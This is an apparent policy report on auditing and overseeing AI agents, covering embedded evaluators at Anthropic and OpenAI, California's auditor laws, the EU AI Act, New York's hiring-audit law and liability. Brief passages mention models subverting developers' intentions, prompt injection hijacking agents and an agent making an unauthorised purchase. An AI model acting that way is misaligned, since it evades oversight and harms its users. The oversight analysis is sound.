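Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluations, though it would prefer pooled or government funding, which does not exist yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding agent, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic run a joint business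 group.

This appears to breach the condition that evaluators have no other significant business with the company. Anthropic's own criteria are that evaluators hold no equity in the company and don't depend on it financially. Accenture is so large that it may well meet those criteria, but a firm can want to keep a client without depending on it.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds two concerns, that evaluators may have too few resources and that their findings may carry little weight in a company's decisions. Its proposed remedy is to have the developer make specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or disprove and report on publicly. At OpenAI, Apollo will test four claims:

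1. Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
2. Demanding tests do not provoke subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Any reasoning behind it would be detectable.

A specific claim is harder to evade than a general promise of safety, but this method doesn't test claims the developer never makes. The company behind the invented assistant might gladly claim that the tool always asks before it files, which an auditor could check, but it has no reason to claim that the tool doesn't lengthen the tribunal's queue.

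The Evaluator Forum wants evaluators to have direct access to a company's board, but none of its five conditions requires the company to act on their findings. An agreement could at least set a date for a public reply and let the same evaluators test the fix. The OpenAI pilot shows why this retesting matters, since the evaluators had only the company's assurance that the patches worked.

### Small teams and a disputed pledge

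Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag after Anthropic's announcement that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He pointed out that large banks get teams of resident examiners with rotating staff and decades of established practice. METR's six people could spend most of their time keeping up with the documents an employee can open.

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack is evidence for this worry. The team had three people and a total of six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). It had so much material that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement it considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

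Other security professionals quoted alongside Krell welcomed the arrangement, and John Strand of Black Hills Information Security hoped it would become standard. Krell would also rather have it than not, as long as people treat it as a pilot. Small teams can find faults, as the two researchers in the OpenAI pilot did in three weeks. But when a small team finds nothing, readers can't tell whether the system is sound or the team had no time to examine it. Apollo plans to list the questions it could not assess, and METR will describe the limits of its work at Anthropic. An overseer should read these disclosures before the findings.

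In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access", but the November terms are much narrower. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that, by her reading, only two of the four assessors may talk to employees and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could easily deter someone with a concern about her managers.

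Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI had fired, called the pledge an "awkward overpromise". Some of these critics have their own disputes with the company, including Korbak and Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. But Apollo's own account of its terms supports the central complaint. Mowshowitz, who welcomes the agreements because nobody forced OpenAI to make them, also concludes that they don't meet the pledge.

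OpenAI replies that it is giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. The lack of standards is real, but it doesn't explain the shortfall, because Altman himself chose the standard that OpenAI fell short of, and Anthropic had given one evaluator something close to it a month earlier. A better defence is that these are first-phase agreements, which can be tested when OpenAI renews or replaces them.

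### California's rules for auditors

California became the first US state to regulate who may audit AI when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, on 9 September 2026. Neither law requires companies to be audited. A law firm's summary on Mondaq explains the requirements for auditors.

AB 1405 creates a compulsory register of auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody in California may offer or conduct a "covered" audit without being on it. An audit is covered if it assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. If an auditor breaks the rules, the state's Government Operations Agency can remove it from the register and refer it to the attorney general.

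The independence rules bar an auditor from taking on an audit if a financial, business or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. The auditor also may not evaluate its own earlier work, or assign anyone who held material responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit within the previous 12 months. If Accenture's evaluations ever counted as covered audits, its business with Anthropic might be a problem under the first rule.

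Each report must set out its scope and aims, the results with supporting documents, and how the company should correct any deficiencies. It must also state the audit's limitations and whether the company followed its own safety standards, and include a signed statement of compliance.

SB 813 adds a voluntary second tier. Auditors that demonstrate expertise in assessing AI risks can become Independent Verification Organizations, which must report every year on their methods, governance and relevant funding. The state approves these organisations, but a company chooses among them, so they are closer to contracted auditors than to bank examiners.

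An executive order of 18 September moved some deadlines forward by about a year. The agency must publish its criteria for the second tier by 1 May 2027. Mondaq's summary gives two dates for opening the register, 1 May and 1 December 2027, so auditors should check the order itself. Newsom also asked for advice by 16 November 2026 on whether to place state-approved auditors inside frontier companies.

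The most contentious part of SB 813 concerns lawsuits. If someone sues a company over harm caused by its model, the company's audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The meaning is unclear, though Mondaq's summary suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The argument for such a clause is that companies have little reason to buy a voluntary audit unless they get something for it. Against it, the company picks and pays the auditor, while the person whose claim the audit weakens had no say in it and may never have heard of it.

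Courts could disregard an audit unless it tested the part of the tool that failed, in the version in use at the time. Suppose a parking warden in the invented city sues because the assistant's filing falsely implied that she had lied about a sign. The company produces a favourable audit, which confirms that the assistant asks drivers before it files but did not test how the assistant handles old photographs. If the court reduced her compensation because of that audit, it would reward the company for checking something unrelated to the failure.

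### Most audits stop at the model

OpenAI's four assessors will study models, training and safeguards, and California's covered audits examine internal controls. Both are system audits, so they would miss the queue at the hypothetical tribunal. The Evaluator Forum also wants evaluators to examine significant incidents of real-world harm, but the queue may never count as such an incident.

An evaluator can't infer effects on people from a test of the model. In *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, Chen, Rabanser and colleagues call for research on what agents can do, how they interact with people, and how they affect institutions. They warn that results at one of these levels may not carry over to the next. They cite a METR trial in which software developers, contrary to expectations, took longer to do their tasks with AI tools than without them.

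Privacy rules further limit what auditors can see. The Evaluator Forum's access condition exempts sensitive data that belongs to customers and other third parties, and Anthropic excludes customer data from METR's access. These protections are reasonable, but harm to third parties would often show up in customer records. In the invented example, an evaluator embedded at the developer could read the training code and the monitoring rules without learning which appeals the assistant had filed.

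### Access for an outcome audit

An embedded evaluator needs the consent of only one company, while an outcome auditor in the invented city needs data from several organisations, some of which have no contract with the developer.

| What the auditor needs | Who holds it | What she uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Reference numbers and dates of the assistant's filings | The operator | Telling the assistant's appeals from all the others |
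| Dates of launches and of changes to the model or template | The developer and the operator | Choosing which periods to compare |
| Dates of every appeal and decision, and monthly capacity, over several years | The tribunal | Measuring how long people wait |
| Fines that nobody appealed | The city | Finding drivers whom the wait put off |
| Filing counts for competing assistants | Other operators | Separating one product's effect from another's |
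| The same monthly figures from a similar city | That city and its tribunal | Estimating what would have happened without the assistant |

The auditor doesn't need drivers' names for most of this. The operator can send the tribunal a list of reference numbers, and the tribunal can mark those appeals in its own files, replace each name with a code, and pass the dates to her. She can then also track how long the 7,000 drivers a month who did not use the assistant wait, and the operator never sees their files.

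The auditor needs more access to answer some questions. To check successful appeals against the evidence, she has to read some filings in full, which an independent adjudicator could release without the drivers' names. She may also want to interview people who gave up on appealing, in which case the city has to contact them for her and ask whether they agree.

The two types of audit work better together. If the outcome auditor finds that false statements rose after a certain date, an evaluator inside the developer can test the update released that day and find out which other products received it. The agreements with both should let them share such findings, because a strict confidentiality clause could stop the evaluator from reporting back to the outcome auditor.

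The outcome auditor also has to be independent of the tribunal, which controls the figures on capacity and has its own reason to blame software for delays. If the tribunal alone commissioned the audit, it could ask how many appeals the assistant files without asking why the tribunal decides only 10,000 a month. A public body with no stake in either answer would be a better choice to appoint the auditor and set her questions, after hearing from the operator, the tribunal and drivers who have waited for decisions.

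## Legal powers and what required audits have achieved

Even a public body with no stake in the result can't audit the hypothetical appeals assistant if the operator refuses to hand over its filing numbers. The audit requires an authority with the legal power to demand data, and preferably to order changes and publish findings. Most new legal powers over AI concern models and severe dangers, but two laws, New York City's Local Law 144 and the EU's Digital Services Act, already require audits that deal with effects on people.

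### The European Commission's powers over models

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Articles 91 to 93 of the Act let it demand documents and information, and test a model, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. It can tell a provider to comply with the rules, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

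These powers partly cover downstream outcomes. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. But the Act ties these risks to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and writing a parking appeal does not require those capabilities. The Commission also sends its demands to the model's provider, which has no record of how long drivers in the invented city wait.

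### Why the AI Act fits agents badly

The EU's legislators drafted the Act before capable agents existed. In *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) argue that the Act applies to agents in principle but falls short in practice. Their most convincing example is the "stop button" that Article 14 requires for high-risk systems. Stopping an agent doesn't undo the orders it has placed or the payments it has made. If someone stopped the invented assistant at the end of a month, the tribunal would still have 5,000 appeals from it.

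Other rules are based on assumptions that are often untrue of agents. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, but an agent that allocates housing assistance must balance speed, fairness and fraud prevention, so there is no single correct answer. The Act's data rules are written for developers who assemble a dataset before launch, but an agent keeps collecting information as it works. The Act also requires some organisations to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights, but Gardhouse and Oueslati object that these assessments are periodic and that the requirement leaves out many important uses, such as private hiring.

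Their point about security is less persuasive. They argue that the attacks listed in the Act don't match prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or email take control of an agent. But the list includes inputs designed to make a model commit a mistake, and a hidden instruction arguably is one. A clearer gap is that only model providers have to address misuse, while companies that build agents on those models have only general cybersecurity duties.

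For tools with many users, the most important gap concerns harm that arises from interactions between agents, even when no single output is harmful. The code of practice for general-purpose models acknowledges this risk but doesn't specify how to reduce it or whether the model's provider is responsible for it. Gardhouse and Oueslati want technical standards and official guidance to fill these gaps. Guidance would be quicker than a new law, but it can't extend the duties for high-risk systems to tools outside that category, which probably include the invented assistant.

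### American promises, investigations and bills

In September 2026, the heads of six large technology companies signed the White House Accord on AI with President Trump. The accord is voluntary and, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), relies largely on measures such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors. A company that keeps this promise may learn something useful about its models. But the accord gives no authority the power to demand data such as a tribunal's waiting times, or to penalise a company that breaks its word.

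The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can compel companies to produce documents and testimony, and can publish reports that leave out trade secrets. It can also act against deceptive or unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and its benefits don't outweigh that injury. On 30 September, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies.

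This test is about outcomes. If the operator of the invented assistant falsely promised drivers that they would win, the FTC would have a straightforward deception case. It would find the queue much harder to challenge. Drivers can't avoid the wait, but the FTC would have to show that the operator's conduct caused it and weigh the delay against the benefit to drivers who now get unjust fines cancelled.

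The agency is also less independent than it was. In 2024, the Supreme Court ruled that judges should no longer defer to agencies' interpretations of the law (Caputo 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*). In June 2026, in a case about an FTC commissioner, it ruled that Congress cannot protect the heads of such agencies from dismissal by the president. Trump, who has encouraged "self-policing" by AI companies, could therefore replace the people in charge of the inquiry.

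Legislatures can ask about anything, including a queue that no regulator is responsible for. Committees of the US Congress can subpoena documents, question witnesses in public and publish their findings, but they can't order a company to change its product. Public questioning also doesn't guarantee answers. When an Australian Senate committee on AI reported in November 2024, its chair complained that Amazon, Google and Meta had avoided answering questions about how they used Australians' data.

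Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the Democrats plan to investigate, among other things, whether AI companies disclose safety incidents. A new cross-party House caucus also intends to investigate why AI systems malfunction. It will rely on its members' contacts in industry and government because a caucus, unlike a committee, cannot issue subpoenas.

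Several bills would create stronger powers. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in June by the Republican Jay Obernolte, would require independent audits, incident reports and continuing safety assessments from frontier developers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". Lau and colleagues cite a report that the Democrat Lori Trahan is rewriting the bill and may add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Other proposals would require companies to keep a way to shut down their systems, or would ban superintelligence.

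It is uncertain which of these ideas could pass. The Associated Press reports that, as of 4 December, lawmakers had not agreed whether a federal law should override state laws or whether the Senate needs a new committee for AI. Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back. The leading proposals also focus on models or incidents rather than everyday use. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act is closer to everyday use. It would let verified agents work on major online platforms if they act in the consumer's best interest, but that condition doesn't protect third parties.

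| Authority or agreement | What it can demand or order | Would it reach the invented tribunal's queue? |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, over general-purpose models | Information, access to the model, changes, withdrawal and fines | Probably not, unless the delay came from a systemic risk of an advanced model |
| White House Accord | Nothing, because companies take part voluntarily | No |
| Federal Trade Commission | Documents, testimony and an end to unfair or deceptive practices | Possibly, if it could prove that the operator caused a substantial injury |
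| Committee of the US Congress | Documents and testimony, which it can publish | It could investigate the queue but not order a remedy |
| Secretary of Commerce, if the FRONTIER Act passed | Suspension of a frontier model | No, because a backlog is not an imminent catastrophe |

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires a narrow kind of outcome audit. Employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must hire an independent auditor every year to compare how the tool treats people of different sexes and races, and must publish a summary. Job applicants are affected third parties, since the tool's results affect them but the employer is its user.

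The main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 30% of women and 50% of men, the women's impact ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.6. US agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. City guidance says that employers don't have to act on the result, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. An employer could therefore publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool.

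For tools that score applicants, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which may have little to do with who gets an interview. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each are above the median. The impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, 16 men and 4 women, the impact ratio for interviews is 4% ÷ 16% = 0.25.

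An impact ratio also can't detect harm that falls on every group equally. If the invented assistant won 40% of its appeals for English speakers and 40% for Portuguese speakers, the ratio would be 1 no matter how long everyone had to wait.

### Employers decide whether the law applies

Very few employers seem to have published audits. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students look for them as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and job listings. These searches and follow-up emails, in October and November 2023, turned up audit reports from 18 of 391 employers. Thirteen employers had posted the notice that tells applicants about the tool, and 11 had published both.

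The other employers may not have broken the law. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law might therefore apply to only one of two employers using identical software. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and outsiders have no formal way to challenge that decision.

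An employer without a published audit may have no such tool, may have decided its tool isn't covered, or may be withholding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance", because researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Of the 26 employers that answered the team's emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

The sample was mostly companies that hire Cornell graduates. The students didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices sent only to applicants. A larger sample would give a better estimate of how many employers publish audits, but it couldn't show how many are breaking the law, because nobody knows how many use a tool that the law covers.

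Employers also have a reason not to publish bad results. The maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year for a single violation, but a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a related study believed that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Some of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

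New York State strengthened this incentive in December 2025, when it amended its human rights law to recognise claims over discriminatory effects even if the employer didn't intend them. Employers now run a clearer legal risk if they ignore an audit with unfavourable results, but also if they publish it.

### Auditors often lacked the right data

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the much lower figure in the Cornell study, which counted individual ratios, because each audit contains many ratios and a single low one places it in the 53%.

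In 83% of the audits, the employer didn't know the race or sex of some applicants, so the auditor left those applicants out. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could affect selection rates. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom *s* were selected, and *x* other applicants didn't state their group, the group's true selection rate lies between *s*/(*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*).

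Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, which gives the women an impact ratio of 0.8. Another 25 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 25 were women the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would fall to 32% (40 of 125) and their impact ratio to 0.64. If all 25 were women it selected, the ratio would rise to 1.04.

Under this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check might really be below 0.8. If the missing applicants instead resembled the known ones in sex and race, the figure would be 28%. The second assumption is more realistic but still leaves much doubt about audits that seem to clear a tool.

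The law also lets auditors pool records from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can publish an audit that contains little or none of its own data, even if its cutoff score for rejecting applicants differs from the other employers'. Another 16% of the reports used "test data" instead of records from real hiring. In at least one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the results did not measure how the tool treats people.

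Better rules would have prevented some of this. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the city left auditors to decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The law also imposes duties only on employers, but most employers lease their tools, so the vendors hold the information about how the tools work.

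Readers also have trouble comparing audits over time. Some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, and Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 follow-ups to only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. They want a public register that keeps all audits, including old ones, and lists each tool's version number. Such a register would be cheap and would help anyone overseeing a tool that gets updated.

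### Hardly anyone checked the audits

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective". New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mostly on complaints, but 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

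The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and publication. The comparison does not cover employers that had published no audit, because researchers had compiled the list of 32 from companies that had published one.

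The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to record complaints properly, monitor whether employers repeat their audits each year, and consult the city's technology office. But it declined to study why there were so few complaints, to create a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. It said it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which is a weak defence because most of the test complaints were misdirected.

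Accounts differ on whether the department could have done more. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to investigate proactively, while Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells these audits, report that the law allows proactive enforcement. The department blamed a shortage of resources rather than a lack of authority. That shortage may be easing, as WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) describes a bigger budget, more staff and a new commissioner who has made algorithmic decisions an early priority.

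### Europe's audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act takes a broader approach, requiring audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designates these services based on their user numbers, so a company can't exempt itself by reinterpreting what its software does. Amazon and Zalando challenged their designations at the EU's General Court and lost in 2025.

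Each of these companies must go through a yearly cycle:

1. It assesses the systemic risks of its service, including illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children. It must also do this before launching a feature that is likely to have a critical effect on those risks.
2. It takes reasonable measures to reduce the risks it finds.
3. It pays an independent auditor, who has a right to the relevant data and premises, to check whether it has met its duties.
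4. If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the company has a month to adopt the recommendations or explain what it will do instead.
5. It publishes the audit report and its risk assessment, with confidential material removed.

Researchers provide a check separate from the audit. Since October 2025, a national regulator has been able to approve a research project on systemic risks and require the platform to supply data that isn't public. With the right data, researchers can study harm that an audit may not measure. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that the audit is mainly about compliance. An auditor can therefore confirm that a company assessed a risk to children without measuring how many children were harmed.

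Companies published the first audit reports in late 2024, and large accounting and consulting firms conducted most of the audits. Their effect is hard to judge because the Commission's best-known actions came from its own investigations, which it had opened earlier.

One case concerned TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people with points for watching videos. TikTok launched the rewards in France and Spain in April 2024 without first submitting a risk assessment. The Commission opened proceedings that month, TikTok suspended the scheme, and in August the company made a binding commitment to withdraw it from the EU. The duty to assess the risk in advance allowed the Commission to act within weeks, without having to prove that the rewards had already made children addicted.

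The Commission was much slower with X. It opened an investigation in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Researchers get little immediate benefit from a right to data if enforcing it takes two years.

| | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether the law applies | The employer | The Commission, from user numbers |
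| What data auditors have | Often incomplete, pooled or artificial | A legal right to the platform's relevant data |
| What a bad result leads to | No required change | A response within a month, and possible action by the Commission |
| What the audit measures | Differences in selection between groups | Whether the platform has met its duties |

The hypothetical appeals assistant would fall outside both laws. It doesn't make hiring decisions, and a tool that files 5,000 appeals a month would have far fewer than 45 million users. Yet it files 42% of the tribunal's appeals (5,000 ÷ 12,000). A law could cover such effects by basing its threshold on a tool's share of the requests a public service receives. The service would need to identify which requests came from the tool, which is another reason for agents to carry identifiers.

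Such a law could combine the better parts of the two existing ones. It could require a specific measurement, such as how long people who don't use the tool wait, as Local Law 144 does for selection rates. Like the Digital Services Act, it could also let a public authority decide who is covered and require the company to respond to a bad result.

### When public bodies use agents themselves

A government may also be the operator. Caputo notes that US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them as "high-impact". Many of these systems aren't agents. When public bodies do use agents, two kinds of auditor can examine the results without a company's invitation. Inspectors general work inside US federal agencies and report to Congress as well as to the agency's head. National audit offices usually report to parliament.

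In an early example from 2022, the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms that Dutch public bodies used and found that six failed to meet one or more of its basic requirements. The court chose the nine itself, so the result is not an estimate for the whole government. No agency could keep the result private. Government auditors generally can't order an agency to stop using an algorithm, however, and their independence has limits. For example, President Trump dismissed more than a dozen US inspectors general in January 2025.

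Public auditors also need to know which tools exist. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) describes a follow-up audit in which the State Comptroller criticised New York City for relying on its agencies to report their own AI tools. The city replied that its latest annual list contained a record number of tools. That may reflect better reporting or more AI use, and it is impossible to tell which from a list of what agencies chose to report.

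The state's own agencies had similar problems. *State audit warns of major gaps in oversight as AI spreads* (2025) reports that only one of the agencies the Comptroller examined, the Department of Motor Vehicles, had a policy requiring review, and it had no specific procedures to enforce that policy. The Comptroller recommended regular audits and planned to propose a law requiring independent ones.

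An agency that lists all its tools may still check them at the wrong times. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six officials from six German agencies about how they oversee digital projects. Specialists in data protection or security became involved for specific events, such as a new project or a new type of data, and oversight generally stopped after they gave approval. Some project teams saw these specialists as adversaries and reduced the scope of their plans before consulting them.

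Agents make this arrangement harder to sustain because they can take new actions every minute and use data from several departments. A specialist who must approve each significant change would soon be overwhelmed. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner recommend giving more of the daily oversight to the staff who know the work, with some central control. But their interviewees said that staff outside digital units often lacked technical skills and were already overworked, so the recommendation requires training and time as well as reorganisation.

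Six interviews can't show how common these problems are, especially since all the officials came from a course that one of the researchers coordinated. The findings are also mostly about ordinary digital projects, and the researchers infer from them what would happen with agents. That kind of inference is common. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) reviewed highly cited research on AI in government and found that 41% of the papers drew conclusions broader than the systems they had studied could support. An overseer should check whether research on "AI" concerned an agent, a chatbot or a set of fixed rules like those behind Robodebt.

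Caputo proposes legal changes that would continue oversight after approval. Agencies would keep a file on each AI system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. If an update changed a system enough to amount to a new rule, the agency would have to follow the procedure for changing a rule.

Suppose the invented tribunal used an agent to sort appeals, and an update made it reject every photograph more than a month old. Drivers would face a new rule of evidence that no official had adopted. Under Caputo's proposal, the tribunal would have to notice this change and justify it openly. It could notice the change only by testing the new version on old appeals and comparing the results, since the developer might describe the update as a minor improvement.

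He also wants courts to give weight to an agency's decisions if the agency has audited its AI against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. One audit could cover thousands of similar decisions, so judges would not have to examine the same software in every case. But as with California's SB 813, courts would need to check that the audit had tested the part of the system in dispute.

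## Assigning responsibility and compensating those harmed

Regulators and auditors may make a tool safer for later users, but people it has already harmed need someone to correct the mistake or compensate them. Suppose the tribunal in the invented city checks the filing that says "there was no sign", finds the sign and rejects the appeal. The driver had a good case because the ticket machine was broken, but the assistant left that out, so she pays a $60 fine. The parking warden also loses $900 in pay because the city suspends her for a week while it investigates whether she made up the sign. The driver has a contract with the operator, but the warden has never dealt with any of the companies involved.

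### Many hands

The map service supplied an old photograph, the developer's model did not account for its date, the operator's template overstated what the photograph showed, and the driver approved the form. Each party can blame the others. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) calls this the "many hands problem".

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, OpenAI, December 2023) gives a similar example. A user asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, but the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the operator could have required approval for purchases, the user could have made the purchases himself, and the airline could have required a person's consent. Any of them could have prevented the loss, so each can blame the others, and the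 one who ends up paying may have had no reasonable way to prevent it.

Shavit and colleagues propose that at least one "human entity", meaning a person, company or other legal body, should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes. This would stop companies from blaming the software, but it doesn't settle who should pay, which they suggest depends on the setting. More of the responsibility may fall on a hospital doctor who uses an agent to make diagnoses, but if a company sells the same agent to patients as an app, more may fall on the company. The proposal also covers only direct harm, so it wouldn't make anyone accountable for indirect harms such as the longer queue at the tribunal.

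Three years later, this is still a proposal, and the United States has no federal statute on liability for AI agents. Eastland reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026) that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks want developers to pay for harm under existing law. But she finds few precedents for who has to pay or how careful a company must be.

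### Agency law

Agency law covers relationships in which one party, the agent, acts for another, the principal, and under its control. An agent's acts within its authority usually bind the principal. Software can't be an agent in this legal sense because an agent must be a person or an organisation that can hold rights and owe duties. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that American law instead treats a program as an instrument of whoever uses it, so a company can't escape liability by claiming that its software acted alone.

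In the parking example, both the driver and the operator use the assistant. A court might treat the operator as the driver's agent, much like a firm that handles claims for a fee. The operator would then owe her care and loyalty, which would help her recover the $60. But she might also be held responsible for the statement the operator filed in her name, even though she approved it in good faith.

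Legal scholars disagree about how much more agency law can do. Kolt uses it to identify the problems of delegating to software, but argues that the usual remedies work badly. Bonuses and penalties influence people because they care about money. A developer could program an agent to value its own money, but this would create a conflict of interest with its user. Many of an agent's mistakes also come from incompetence rather than disloyalty, and its speed makes it expensive to monitor. Kolt therefore argues that the people and companies that develop and operate agents should be liable.

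In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) object to applying rules for human agents directly to software. They treat agency law as a list of harms to avoid, such as an agent exceeding its authority, and look for technical ways to prevent them. One is the API, an interface through which one program sends requests to another, because the service receiving the requests can limit what an agent may do. They also think software agents can be monitored better than human agents.

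The hypothetical tribunal's API could reject filings that rely on old photographs. This would have spared both the driver and the warden, which is better for them than a lawsuit. But the check works only if agents use the API, and many use ordinary web pages as a person would. It also doesn't compensate anyone when it fails. Desai and Riedl's approach is therefore more useful for preventing harm, and Kolt's for deciding who pays afterwards.

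They also propose training agents in the duty of loyalty that human agents owe. This could protect the driver from an operator that put its own profits first, but it wouldn't protect the warden because, as Kolt points out, an agent that serves one user's interests may do so at other people's expense.

### Negligence

A negligence claim generally requires a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, a legally recognised injury, and a causal link between the failure and the injury, as Keith explains in *Panel* (2026).

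The driver could argue that a competent operator would have checked the photograph's date and asked whether the ticket machine was working. The operator would reply that she read and approved the false statement. She might answer that she couldn't remember whether there was a sign and had relied on the assistant to check. Her claim against the developer is weaker because its model described the photograph correctly.

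The warden would first have to show that the operator owed her a duty. Courts are often reluctant to make a company pay for strangers' purely financial losses, partly because one mistake could lead to an unlimited number of claims. She might sue for defamation instead, but many legal systems protect statements made in legal proceedings from such claims.

Nobody yet knows what counts as reasonable care for an agent. Shavit and colleagues want developers, operators and users to agree on basic good practices, so that investigators can see who didn't follow them. If nearly every operator checked the dates of photographs, it would be easier to prove that an operator who skipped this check had been careless.

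### Product liability

Under strict product liability, a person injured by a defective product doesn't have to prove that its maker was careless. It used to be unclear whether this rule covered AI systems, because companies argued that they sold a service. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her son, who had talked with a chatbot. In 2025 a federal court in Florida rejected the company's argument that the chatbot was not a product. According to Moody's *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026*, the judge focused on allegedly defective features, such as the lack of age checks, rather than on the ideas the chatbot expressed. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the features were defective.

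By that reasoning, the invented template could be a defective feature. But product liability traditionally covers injury and property damage, and the driver's fine and the warden's lost pay are neither. A strict liability claim would probably fail even if everyone agreed the template was defective.

Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable. The main argument for strict liability is that outsiders can rarely find out what precautions a company took, and the main objection is that a developer could have to pay for harm that no reasonable precaution would have prevented.

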